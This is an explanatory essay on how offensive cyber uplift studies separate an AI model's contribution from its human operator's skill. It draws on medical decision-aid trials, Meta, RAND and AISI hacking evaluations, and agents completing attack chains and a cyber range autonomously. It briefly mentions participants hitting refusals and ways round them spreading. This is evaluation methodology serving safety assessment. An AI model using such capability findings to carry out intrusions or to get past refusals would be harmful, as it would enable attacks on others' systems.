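# Separating the model's contribution from the operator's skill in studies of AI-assisted hacking

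## What an uplift study compares, and why the credit does not divide by itself

An offensive cyber uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people to hack. Researchers set tasks on purpose-built test systems, give a model to some participants but not others, and compare how far the two groups get. Uplift is how much better people perform with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Most of the models are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They can answer questions, write computer code and, in newer versions, run it. The operator is the person who uses the model to attempt a task.

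Breaking into a defended network normally takes years of practice. The worry behind these studies is that a model could replace that practice, which would put serious attacks within reach of many more people. But each success in such an experiment is the joint work of a person and a model. The score is the same whether a beginner copied every step from the screen or a professional used the model only to save typing.

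People in the field use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the British government's AI institute reserves it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. The paper adds that the word implies an improvement, while a trial may find no effect or a harmful one.

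### Who commissions the studies and what depends on them

Governments and AI companies are the main customers for uplift studies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run a trial with 157 participants, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Much of the other work is not public. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields from biology to law. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The researchers did not expect to publish three of these studies at all, for commercial or security reasons.

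The results inform decisions about releasing models. Each of the large AI companies has published a framework in which it sets thresholds of dangerous ability and promises extra safeguards once a model reaches one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, identifies two thresholds that appear in some form across the frameworks. A model reaches the first if it significantly enables people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack with no human involved.

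The wording of a threshold affects what evaluators need to measure. In the frameworks as of January 2026, Amazon's threshold was material uplift to a "moderately skilled actor" beyond what other public tools offer. Only an experiment with moderately skilled people can show that directly. OpenAI's thresholds mostly described what a model can automate, which evaluators can test without a human operator. Microsoft's highest level covered both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift.

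A model reaches the cyber threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI. Google may then release it to the public only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards suffice). Human uplift studies are also among the evaluations that providers can use to meet the European Union's code of practice for AI models, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

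### Tasks, tools and the control arm

Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises in which the participant proves success by recovering a hidden piece of text, the flag. This makes them easy to score. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, contrast CTFs with penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. A penetration tester has to choose which leads to pursue, judge when the evidence is good enough to report, and keep away from machines that the client has not authorised, all of which a CTF settles in advance.

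Some studies join tasks into an attack chain, a sequence of steps that makes up a whole intrusion, with each step depending on the last. Researchers can give a point for every completed step or count only completed chains. A participant who completes four steps out of five scores 80% under the first method and zero under the second.

The form of the model matters as much as the form of the task. With a chatbot, the operator reads a suggestion, types the command, and reports what happened. An agent runs commands and reacts to the results itself, so the operator may do little beyond stating the goal. RAND first gave a set of challenges to people advised by 2025 chatbots. It then used the same challenges with 2026 agents under minimal supervision, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

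To find out what the model changes, researchers need to know how similar people would have done without it. They assign access to the model at random because people who like using AI may be better hackers, younger or more patient than people who avoid it. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and everything else, so any sizeable difference in results comes from access to the model. In small trials, one group can still be stronger by chance. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by sorting their 40 participants into 20 pairs of similar experience and randomly choosing one member of each pair to receive the model.

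The participants who work without the model form the control arm, and the meaning of the result depends on what they may use instead. Usually they have ordinary web search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports an eight-week laboratory trial, shows how much effort it can take to keep models out of the control arm. Participants worked on laptops provided by the study. The control arm could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and could read discussion forums but not post to them, while the researchers blocked language models on both the device and the network. The other arm had all the same websites and the models as well. The trial therefore measured what models add to the internet, which is less than what they add when people have no other resources. Paskov and colleagues heard of some control arms with only basic search and others with human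 experts on hand, and an uplift figure from one kind of study does not carry over to the other.

### The same problem in medicine

*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey of the field, traces doctors' use of computer advice back to 1971, when a program at Leeds University attempted to diagnose acute abdominal pain. An uplift study examines the same arrangement, in which a skilled person works with an adviser that is often right and sometimes wrong. The doctor may follow bad advice (automation bias) or fail to act on good advice, so the result depends on how well the two work together as well as on how much each knows.

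In 2009 the informatics researcher Charles Friedman proposed what he called the fundamental theorem of his field, which states that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, propose a stronger version, in which a health system that keeps improving the collaboration between people and AI will outperform either alone. Both are claims that an experiment can contradict, not mathematical theorems. Testing the stronger one also requires measuring how the AI performs alone.

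In medicine, that measurement has shown that people can gain little from a model that scores well on its own. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only, and the model made no significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who did not have it. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system designed for collaboration, which set out where its opinion and theirs agreed and differed. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent with traditional resources to 82 or 85, depending on who gave an opinion first. The system alone scored 90, though its lead over the assisted clinicians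 was not statistically significant.

Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a high score for the model alone is no proof that doctors think better with its help. This applies to hacking most directly when the model is a chatbot, because a person can weigh a chatbot's suggestion before acting on it, as a clinician can weigh a proposed diagnosis. An agent may act without giving the operator that opportunity.

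### Five scores on a 100-point scale

To describe a pair's work fully, researchers need scores for the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model. They need both scores that involve a person separately for novices and experts. Suppose an experiment gives these averages, out of 100, on one set of tasks. The numbers are invented.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 60 |
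| Person with model | 55 | 75 |
| Model alone | 50 | 50 |

The *access effect* is the average result of people given a model minus the average result of comparable people not given one. It is 35 points for novices (55 − 20) and 15 for experts (75 − 60). The first average includes everyone who received the model, even those who hardly used it, so the access effect reflects how people use the model as well as how good it is.

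The *operator's added value* is the score of person and model together minus the *model-alone score*, which is what the model achieves when nobody with relevant skill guides it. The novice adds 5 points (55 − 50) and the expert 25 (75 − 50). The added value can also be negative. In the 2024 trial with physicians it was roughly −14, since physicians with the model scored 76 and the model alone scored about 90.

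The *skill interaction* is the access effect for novices minus the access effect for experts, here 35 − 15 = 20 points. Access to the model narrows the experts' lead over novices from 40 points to 20.

Finally, the *substitution comparison* sets novices with the model against experts without it. In the example, the novices score almost as high as the experts (55 against 60), which is close to the situation the threshold for non-experts concerns. But randomisation does not cover this comparison, because researchers can randomly assign access to the model but not expertise, and experts differ from novices in more than their knowledge of hacking.

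Experimenters seldom get all five numbers under equal conditions. Yu and colleagues came fairly close in their penetration test, in which 20 people worked alone, 20 worked with an agent, and the same agent worked by itself on an identical network. But they ran the agent alone only once, so it is unclear how much a second run would have differed, and they matched participants by experience without comparing novices and experts as groups. A model-alone score also depends on how much computation the testers allow. AISI, which reports these scores as the length of task a model can handle, estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. It capped the model's text at 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task, and says that the cap understates what leading models can do.

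### Why no share of the credit follows

The five numbers do not determine what fraction of the novice pair's 55 points came from the model. If P is the person's score alone, M the model's score alone and T the pair's score, then the access effect, T − P, is the number of points lost without the model, and the operator's added value, T − M, is the number lost without the person. For the novice pair these are 35 and 5, which add up to 40 and leave 15 of the 55 points unassigned. For the expert pair they are 15 and 25, which also add up to 40 but leave 35 of the 75 points unassigned.

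The remainder, P + M − T, represents progress that, on average, either party would have made without the other, so removing just one of them does not remove it. The five scores do not show which party to credit for it.

In other cases the two differences add up to more than the joint score. Suppose an attack chain has two steps and counts only when both are complete. The person can manage only the first step and the model only the second, so each scores 0 alone and they score 100 together. The access effect and the operator's added value are then both 100, and treating them as shares of the credit would assign 200 points for a result of 100.

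Dividing the credit requires a further rule, and several are available. One could credit the operator with their solo score and the model with the rest, or do the reverse. One could also divide the total in proportion to the two solo scores, or use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Under this rule, each party's credit is the amount the total rises when that party joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. If the model comes before the novice, it adds 50 points; if it comes second, it raises the total from 20 to 55 and so adds 35. The average is 42.5, which leaves 12.5 for the novice. With the expert, the model adds either 50 points or 15, an average of 32.5, and the expert gets 42.5. In effect, the rule splits the unassigned points equally.

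| Rule | Model's part of the novice pair's 55 | Model's part of the expert pair's 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps own solo score, model gets the rest | 35 (64%) | 15 (20%) |
| In proportion to solo scores | 39.3 (71%) | 34.1 (45%) |
| Shapley value | 42.5 (77%) | 32.5 (43%) |
| Model keeps its solo score, operator gets the rest | 50 (91%) | 50 (67%) |

Under all four rules, the model gets most of the credit for the novice's result. For the expert's result, the model's share ranges from a fifth to two thirds, depending on which rule is applied to the same data.

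The Shapley value is attractive because its shares always add up to the total and it treats the two parties alike, but treating them alike is itself a decision. A regulator considering the release of a model wants to know what changes when the model is added to a world that already has the people and their search engines. That fixes the order, and the relevant figures are 35 and 15. A security firm that already runs the model and is wondering whether to keep paying its testers needs the opposite order, for which the figures are 5 and 25. For either of them, averaging over both orders mixes the answer they need with the answer to a different question.

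Averages also don't show how a pair reached its score. If the scale consists of 100 equal tasks, the novice pair's score of 55 may come from the 50 tasks that the model solves alone plus five more. It could also come from only 40 of those 50, because the novice's mistakes spoiled the other ten, plus 15 tasks that the model would have failed alone. The operator's added value is 5 in both cases, but the novice changed the outcome of five tasks in the first and 25 in the second.

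There are four positions on how to determine the model's contribution. The first is that it equals what access to the model adds, which a randomised trial can measure. The second is that evaluators should test the model without a skilled operator, so that nobody's expertise can inflate its score. The third is that no single figure exists, because the same model adds different amounts for people of different skill, so studies should report results for novices and experts separately. The fourth is that evaluators should assign credit by examining the record of prompts, commands and corrections that a particular operator and model used to get into a particular system.

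## The view that the model's contribution is what access adds

People who equate the model's contribution with the access effect start from the decision about whether to release a model. That decision depends on how many more break-ins there would be once people had the model, regardless of how much credit the model should get for each one.

Doctors judge drugs in this way, by how many more patients recover with a drug than without it. When a patient recovers on an antibiotic, the drug and the immune system both contribute, and nobody tries to divide the recovery between them. In *Decision tools in health care*, Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006) extend the argument to aids that advise clinicians, whether on a computer or on paper. They hold that the methods for evaluating a new decision aid are essentially the same as those for a new drug, and that only rigorous designs such as the randomised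 trial can reliably measure what an aid changes.

The method gives a definite result even where the rules for dividing credit disagree. In the two-step chain that neither party could finish alone, people with the model succeed and people without it fail. Researchers also don't have to measure skill, because random assignment balances it between the groups on average. That includes patience, a memory for odd details and familiarity with particular systems, which all help in hacking but are hard to test. Matching participants on years of experience or a written test could leave the groups unequal in these.

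### An effect of assignment

Every participant has two possible scores on a task: Y(1) if the researchers assign them the model, and Y(0) if they do not. Nobody can observe both, because a person who has solved a challenge once cannot come to it fresh a second time. But with random assignment, the average score in each arm estimates what the whole group would have scored under that condition. The access effect is

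access effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The 1 and the 0 stand for what the researchers assigned, and people do not always do as assigned. In an invented trial, each arm has 80 beginners, who score 20 points unaided and 60 with the model, and 20 practised hackers, who score 50 and never use the model even when they have it. The control arm averages 26 points and the model arm 58, so the access effect is 32 points.

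An evaluator might exclude people who ignored the model, believing they can reveal nothing about it. Excluding them leads to quite different results from the same data.

| Comparison | Calculation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned the model, against the whole control arm | 58 − 26 | 32 |
| Only those who used the model, against the whole control arm | 60 − 26 | 34 |
| Those who used the model, against those in the same arm who did not | 60 − 50 | 10 |

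Leaving out people who had access to the model but didn't use it removes the practised hackers from only one arm. Comparing users with non-users means comparing beginners with practised hackers, which makes the model look almost useless even though it tripled the beginners' scores. Only comparing everyone given access with everyone not given it keeps the balance that random assignment created.

Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. The protocol for a hospital trial of computer reminders, *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system to improve patient care*, defends it on the grounds that some doctors will ignore the reminders during the trial, just as doctors ignore such things in everyday practice. This argument applies to hacking only if people neglect the model about as often in the trial as they would outside it. That is doubtful when a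 session lasts an hour or two, since a real attacker has months to learn what a model is good for.

Secret use in the control arm also shrinks the effect. If eight of the 80 beginners there open a model on their phones, the control average rises to 29.2 and the access effect falls to 28.8. More generally, let p be the share of the model arm that uses the model and q the share of the control arm that does so secretly. If using it adds d points, on average, for the people whose use depends on their assignment, then

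access effect = (p − q) × d

which here is (0.80 − 0.08) × 40 = 28.8.

Neglect of the model by people given access and secret use by controls enter the same formula, but they have different implications for a decision about release. People who neglect a model in the trial may well neglect it afterwards, so their scores belong in the estimate. When controls secretly use a model, their scores no longer measure what people can do without it, and the trial understates what the model changes. The biology trial blocked language models in its control arm for this reason. If the question is instead what a new model adds to those already public, the controls should be allowed to use the public models, with a record of which ones they used.

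The informatics researcher Jeremy Wyatt and the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended that field studies of medical systems determine whether clinicians use the system and, if so, how it affects their work and its results. Researchers who record use can also correct for dilution by dividing the access effect by p − q. This gives 28.8 ÷ 0.72 = 40, the gain for beginners who use the model because they were given it. The division is valid only if assignment affects scores only through use. That condition fails if people get discouraged and stop early when they learn that they are in the control arm, or if people with the model keep working longer because they know help is available.

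Use does not guarantee an effect either. Liu and colleagues cite a review of controlled trials in which about a third of computerised decision aids failed to improve what clinicians did. They suggest that clinicians may not have used the aid, may have received its output too late or found it unconvincing, may have lacked the means to act on it, or may already have been doing as well as anyone could. Similarly, in hacking, a model may refuse to answer, an operator may distrust a correct suggestion or be unable to carry it out, and an expert on an easy challenge has little room to improve.

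The access effect does not distinguish between these obstacles, though some will last longer than others. A refusal stops mattering once somebody finds a way round it, and an agent removes the need to carry out advice by hand. If a trial finds no effect because of obstacles like these, its result will go out of date sooner than if the model had nothing useful to offer.

### What came with the computer at Leeds

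A study that randomly assigns access to a model measures the effect of everything the participants received, which is seldom the model alone. Medical researchers met this problem with the Leeds program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The program estimated the probability of each disease by comparing a new patient's symptoms and signs with the records of thousands of earlier patients, using Bayes's theorem (a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence).

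In 1971 the Leeds team ran the program alongside a surgical ward's own doctors for 304 patients, without showing the doctors its diagnoses while they were making theirs. The program alone was right in 91.8 per cent of cases, against 79.6 per cent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks later reported that the doctors also improved during the trial. The proportion of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and surgeons opened far fewer abdomens needlessly. Both figures moved back towards their old levels after the trial closed in August 1972. The team suggested that doctors benefit, at least for a while, from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with a computer. Anyone who had simply compared the ward before and during the trial could have credited the whole improvement to the program's advice.

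*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a later and much larger study, covering eight hospitals, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6 per cent of cases before the computers arrived and in 65.3 per cent afterwards. The study again compared two periods. The team rejected random allocation of patients, partly because the system was meant to educate doctors, and the same doctors would treat patients in both groups.

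In four of the hospitals, the researchers also tried to separate the effects of the package's parts. They divided 112 doctors into groups. One group had only a structured form for recording the patient's history and examination, while the others had the form plus the computer, feedback on their performance, or both.

| What the doctors had | Correct initial diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Usual practice, before the study | 45.7% |
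| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

Accuracy was 19 points higher with the form and computer together than under usual practice. It was 11 points higher among doctors whose only new aid was the paper form, and the computer added another eight. In a regression analysis, which estimates each component's contribution while allowing for the others, forms and computers contributed about equally. No group had the computer without the form, so the eight points are what the computer added once the form was in place. Adams and colleagues do not describe the groups as randomly assigned, so some of the gap may come from differences between the doctors. They warn against crediting the computer with the whole improvement, and they think the package created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly.

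The package also included research assistants. The hospitals obtained the computer's opinion in about three quarters of the possible cases, but in many of these an assistant operated the machine for the doctor. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987 and only two still used it routinely after a year. The effect of supplying a system depends partly on whether people keep using it, and a trial with helpers on hand can hide the chance that they will stop.

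*Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review of this research, concluded that much of the benefit came from structured data collection and some from feedback, and that future work should concentrate on those instead of the computer. It also faulted the studies for poor design and selective reporting. Sutton found further grounds for doubt in a separate test of 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, reported in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989). The program was right 48 to 59 per cent of the time and the clinicians 65 per cent. An amended version of the program reached 56 to 62 per cent.

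Sutton's dismissal of the computer may be too sweeping for the hospitals in the 1986 study. The first doctor to see a patient there was usually a junior, and the program's leading diagnosis was right in 68 per cent of the cases that doctors put to it, well above what those juniors had managed before. Even a program that is less accurate than its users can help them if it makes different mistakes. But results ranged from 92 per cent on one Leeds ward to about half in Scotland, which is a reason to be careful about attributing the improvement to the quality of the advice.

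*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) studied doctors at two hospitals who saw 12,506 patients. Some doctors used structured forms alone, some also had live computer advice, and some had the forms and a computer teaching package. Doctors with live advice did better than those with forms alone, but those with the teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice. Some of the apparent benefit of advice may therefore have come from instruction. This matters when deciding whether to withdraw an aid, because people keep what they have learned. The relapse on the Leeds ward in 1972 suggests that the benefits of feedback and discipline fade more quickly.

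### The equivalent package in a hacking trial

The paper form at Leeds produced what medical researchers call the checklist effect, the improvement that comes from gathering information completely and in order, before any machine has analysed it. Researchers can cancel this effect by giving both arms the checklist. In *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support*, a trial of a computer aid for doctors assessing drivers with dementia, doctors in the control arm had to enter clinical data about their patients too. This also evened out the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know they are being studied. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues had taken a similar precaution much earlier at Leeds, in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (1977). Doctors diagnosed 1,196 patients from a structured case sheet before the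 computer did, so they also had the benefit of the form.

Learning causes a further difficulty, known as carry-over or contamination. If a doctor treats some patients with an aid and others without it, whatever the doctor learns from the aid also benefits the control patients, which shrinks the measured difference. *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* describes its estimate as conservative for this reason, because 15 physicians at one health centre treated patients in both groups. The driving trial avoided the problem by randomising doctors instead of patients.

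In a hacking trial, the prompt is the nearest thing to the structured form. To get useful advice from a chatbot, operators have to write down what they have found, what they have tried and where they are stuck. A beginner may see the next step while writing this, before the model replies. The model's explanations resemble the teaching package, because operators can apply them to later challenges. People in the model arm may also get an introduction to the software, a technician to call on and a reason to keep going, while the controls get none of these.

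A component counts as part of the model's contribution if it would still be there after release. This includes the model's explanations and the need to put the problem into words, since everyone who uses a chatbot gets both, but excludes a training session run by the researchers. A fair trial therefore gives both arms the same technical help, encouragement and training in hacking tools, while only participants in the model arm write prompts and receive explanations.

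Researchers who also want to know why access helps can add a third arm, whose participants have no model but write down after every step what they have found and what they intend to do next. If they do better than ordinary controls, the difference is a checklist effect. If the model arm does better still, the further gain comes from the model's replies and from any other effects of having a model, such as greater willingness to continue. The decision about release, however, depends only on the total gain from access, which two arms are enough to measure.

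### Meta's 2024 experiment and the order of the sessions

Hacking trials that put each person in only one arm avoid carry-over as long as the participants do not share what they learn. Carry-over becomes a problem again when the same people work both with and without a model, as they did in an experiment that Meta ran on its own staff. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 volunteers for the experiment, which was part of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests for the company's Llama 3 models. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but did not specialize in security. The volunteers first spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on another challenge of similar difficulty, during which the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers measured how many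 phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model and were about nine minutes faster per phase. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer with it and were less than two minutes faster per phase. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of either challenge. Some experts found the model good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

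That conclusion is out of date, since it concerns a chatbot from July 2024 and far stronger models have replaced it. The design is still instructive because everyone worked without the model first, so the second hour differed from the first in several respects besides the model. The experiment measured m + g + h, where m is the effect of the model, g is the effect of coming second, and h is any difference in difficulty between the challenges. That sum alone is not enough to determine m. The Meta team acknowledged that people may have applied what they learned in the first hour. They also noted that the second session sometimes overlapped with people's meetings, and that some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt the model while it was still writing.

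The size of g could easily change whether experts appear to gain or lose from the model. If an hour's practice raised everyone's output by a tenth, the model's own effect would be a gain of about 11 per cent for novices and a loss of about 15 per cent for experts. If tiredness and overrunning meetings cut output by a tenth, the model would have added about 36 per cent for novices and 4 per cent for experts. Novices would still benefit more than experts if practice affected both alike, but an hour of practice probably teaches a novice more than an expert.

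A crossover trial fixes the design by giving a random half of the participants the model only in the first session and the others only in the second. The researchers also rotate the challenges so that each appears equally often with and without the model, which cancels h. People who get the model second then show a gain of m + g, and people who get it first show a gain of m − g. The average of the two gains is m, and half the difference between them is g. If the gains were 12 points and 4 points, the model added 8 and practice added 4. Comparing each person with themselves also removes the large differences in skill between people, which would otherwise make the result less precise.

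Averaging the two gains does not fully correct the estimate if people learn from the model. Suppose those who begin with the model learn something that adds c points to their later, unaided score. Their apparent gain from the model falls to m − g − c, and the average becomes m − c/2. The more they learn, the more the trial understates the model's effect. Drug trials can leave a gap between treatments until the first drug has left the body, but people do not reliably forget a technique in a week. Researchers can instead use only the first session, before anything can carry over, but this makes the study an ordinary trial with two separate arms and loses the precision that was the reason for choosing a crossover.

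### The RAND trial of 2025 models

In RAND's trial for AISI, half of the 157 participants used AI tools and the other half worked without them, so the order of sessions cannot explain the results. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level, and Aguirre and colleagues analysed the results by skill tier. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

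Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant in any tier. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

RAND's summary gives the gains without completion rates or margins of error. An increase of 18 percentage points could take novices from 2 per cent to 20, or from 60 to 78. Either would add 18 successful attackers for every hundred who try, but in the first case access would enable something few novices could do before, while in the second it would help with something most could already do. The thresholds in the companies' frameworks are mainly about the first case.

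Counting only completed attacks can miss the model's contribution on the harder chains. If nobody finishes, the measured access effect is zero, no matter how far the model helped people get. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

They also found that novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. They call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to an "execution" boost that would help equally at every stage. They think access gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

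This motivation resembles that of the doctors in 1986, whom the package had encouraged to do their work properly. Any gain from motivation still counts towards the access effect, but it makes the result harder to apply outside the trial. A volunteer facing an unfamiliar challenge may give up without encouragement, whereas a criminal who expects to be paid already has a reason to persist. If much of the gain came from motivation, the trial may overstate how much access helps determined attackers, and its result would apply better to curious people who would otherwise never have started.

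Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and random assignment does not make the comparisons fair, because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the ratio mixes the model's effect on speed with a difference in ability between the finishers in the two arms. Comparing the share of all participants in each arm who had finished after one hour, two hours and so on would avoid this.

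Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those, or about a fifth of everyone with access, had to follow up three or more times. On the access view, these delays should count against the model's contribution, because the public would get the model with its safeguards. But the result then applies only to safeguarded models used by people who had not learned to get round the refusals. It can't be used to estimate the contribution of a model without safeguards, or of a safeguarded model once a reliable way past the refusals has spread.

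The headline gains also combine results from five models, so they don't show the effect of access to any one of them. A regulator considering a new model would need a new trial. This one took five months to run, and RAND published it four months later, on May 28, 2026. Four weeks after that, Sperisen and colleagues reported that AI available in April had made offensive hacking much more accessible than the 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

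## The view that the model should be tested without a skilled operator

By the time RAND published its trial of 2025 chatbots, the public could already install an agent that did far better on the same challenges. People who prefer to test the model by itself think human trials have a more serious problem than this delay. They argue that if someone who knows nothing about hacking can type a sentence and have an agent break in, that person's skill contributed almost nothing to the result. A trial of such people mostly measures how often they interfered with the agent, gave up on it or never learned what it could do. This behavior is specific to the people tested and the time of the trial, and it will change as people get used to the tools.

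Tests without people are also quicker to run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. AISI published the results on 1 December, while RAND's trial took about nine months from start to publication. Unlike a person, a model also starts each attempt afresh, so researchers can run it a dozen times on one network and see how much the results vary.

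Some of the companies' thresholds require this kind of test. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A trial in which people steer the model cannot show that it can do either.

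Until recently, tests of models alone gave reassuring results. According to the news site TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Newer models have made that finding outdated. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network.

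### RAND's retest with Claude Code

In RAND's second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's own trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. Almost none of the trial's participants had solved the harder challenges, though they had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. In the retest, the researchers did little beyond typing straightforward prompts, which contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepping in when a process hung.

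They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attacks that were beyond both novices and fairly advanced technical users in 2025. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Having to install Claude Code may still deter some people, though a chatbot can guide them through it.

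The retest shows what the 2026 package can do, but it is not a controlled comparison with the earlier trial because three things changed at once: the model was newer, the interface was an agent instead of a chatbot, and the operators were RAND's researchers instead of recruited participants. RAND observed only two of the eight possible combinations of model, interface and operator. Most of the improvement came from the interface if the 2025 models would have solved the challenges as agents, and some of it came from the researchers if recruited novices would have got stuck with Claude Code.

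There is some reason to think that the interface mattered. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, two security firms, Wiz Research and Irregular, ran agents on ten laboratory challenges modelled on real vulnerabilities. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RAND's participants had used as chatbots. The agents were generally very good at tasks that the researchers directed them to. The challenges were different from RAND's, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the interface. But they suggest that the 2025 models had more hacking knowledge than RAND's participants managed to draw out.

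The change of operator is harder to assess. RAND's researchers kept hacking knowledge out of their prompts, but they still knew that each challenge had a solution and what a solution would look like. They could also tell when a process had hung, which a beginner might mistake for slow progress or failure. RAND's conclusion that novices can carry out attacks is thus an inference from what its own staff achieved with the sort of prompts a novice might write. The inference is probably right, since the staff did so little. RAND could check it by giving Claude Code to a few dozen beginners, which would cost far less than the original trial.

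Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that an earlier, different model had left on the target, which affects the figures for time and cost. They take this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly cleaned up after a break-in. It is also a form of carry-over, on the target machine. Evaluators can remove it completely by resetting the target before each attempt, which they can't do with a person's memory.

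### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest test reduces the operator's role further. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found their own way in without human help. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

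| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Success on all 12 runs is some evidence of reliability. If a model succeeds on each run with probability s, it succeeds on all 12 with probability s¹². That is below 5 per cent for any s under about 0.78, so a true success rate much lower than 78 per cent is unlikely. This holds only for Zero Energy, and more runs on that network would not show how the model would do on another.

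The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, makes this a cleaner comparison than RAND's retest. AISI gave the old and new models the same objective on the same network, with no human operator, so most of the difference in results must come from the models. The comparison shows how much the newer models improve on an older one, but AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

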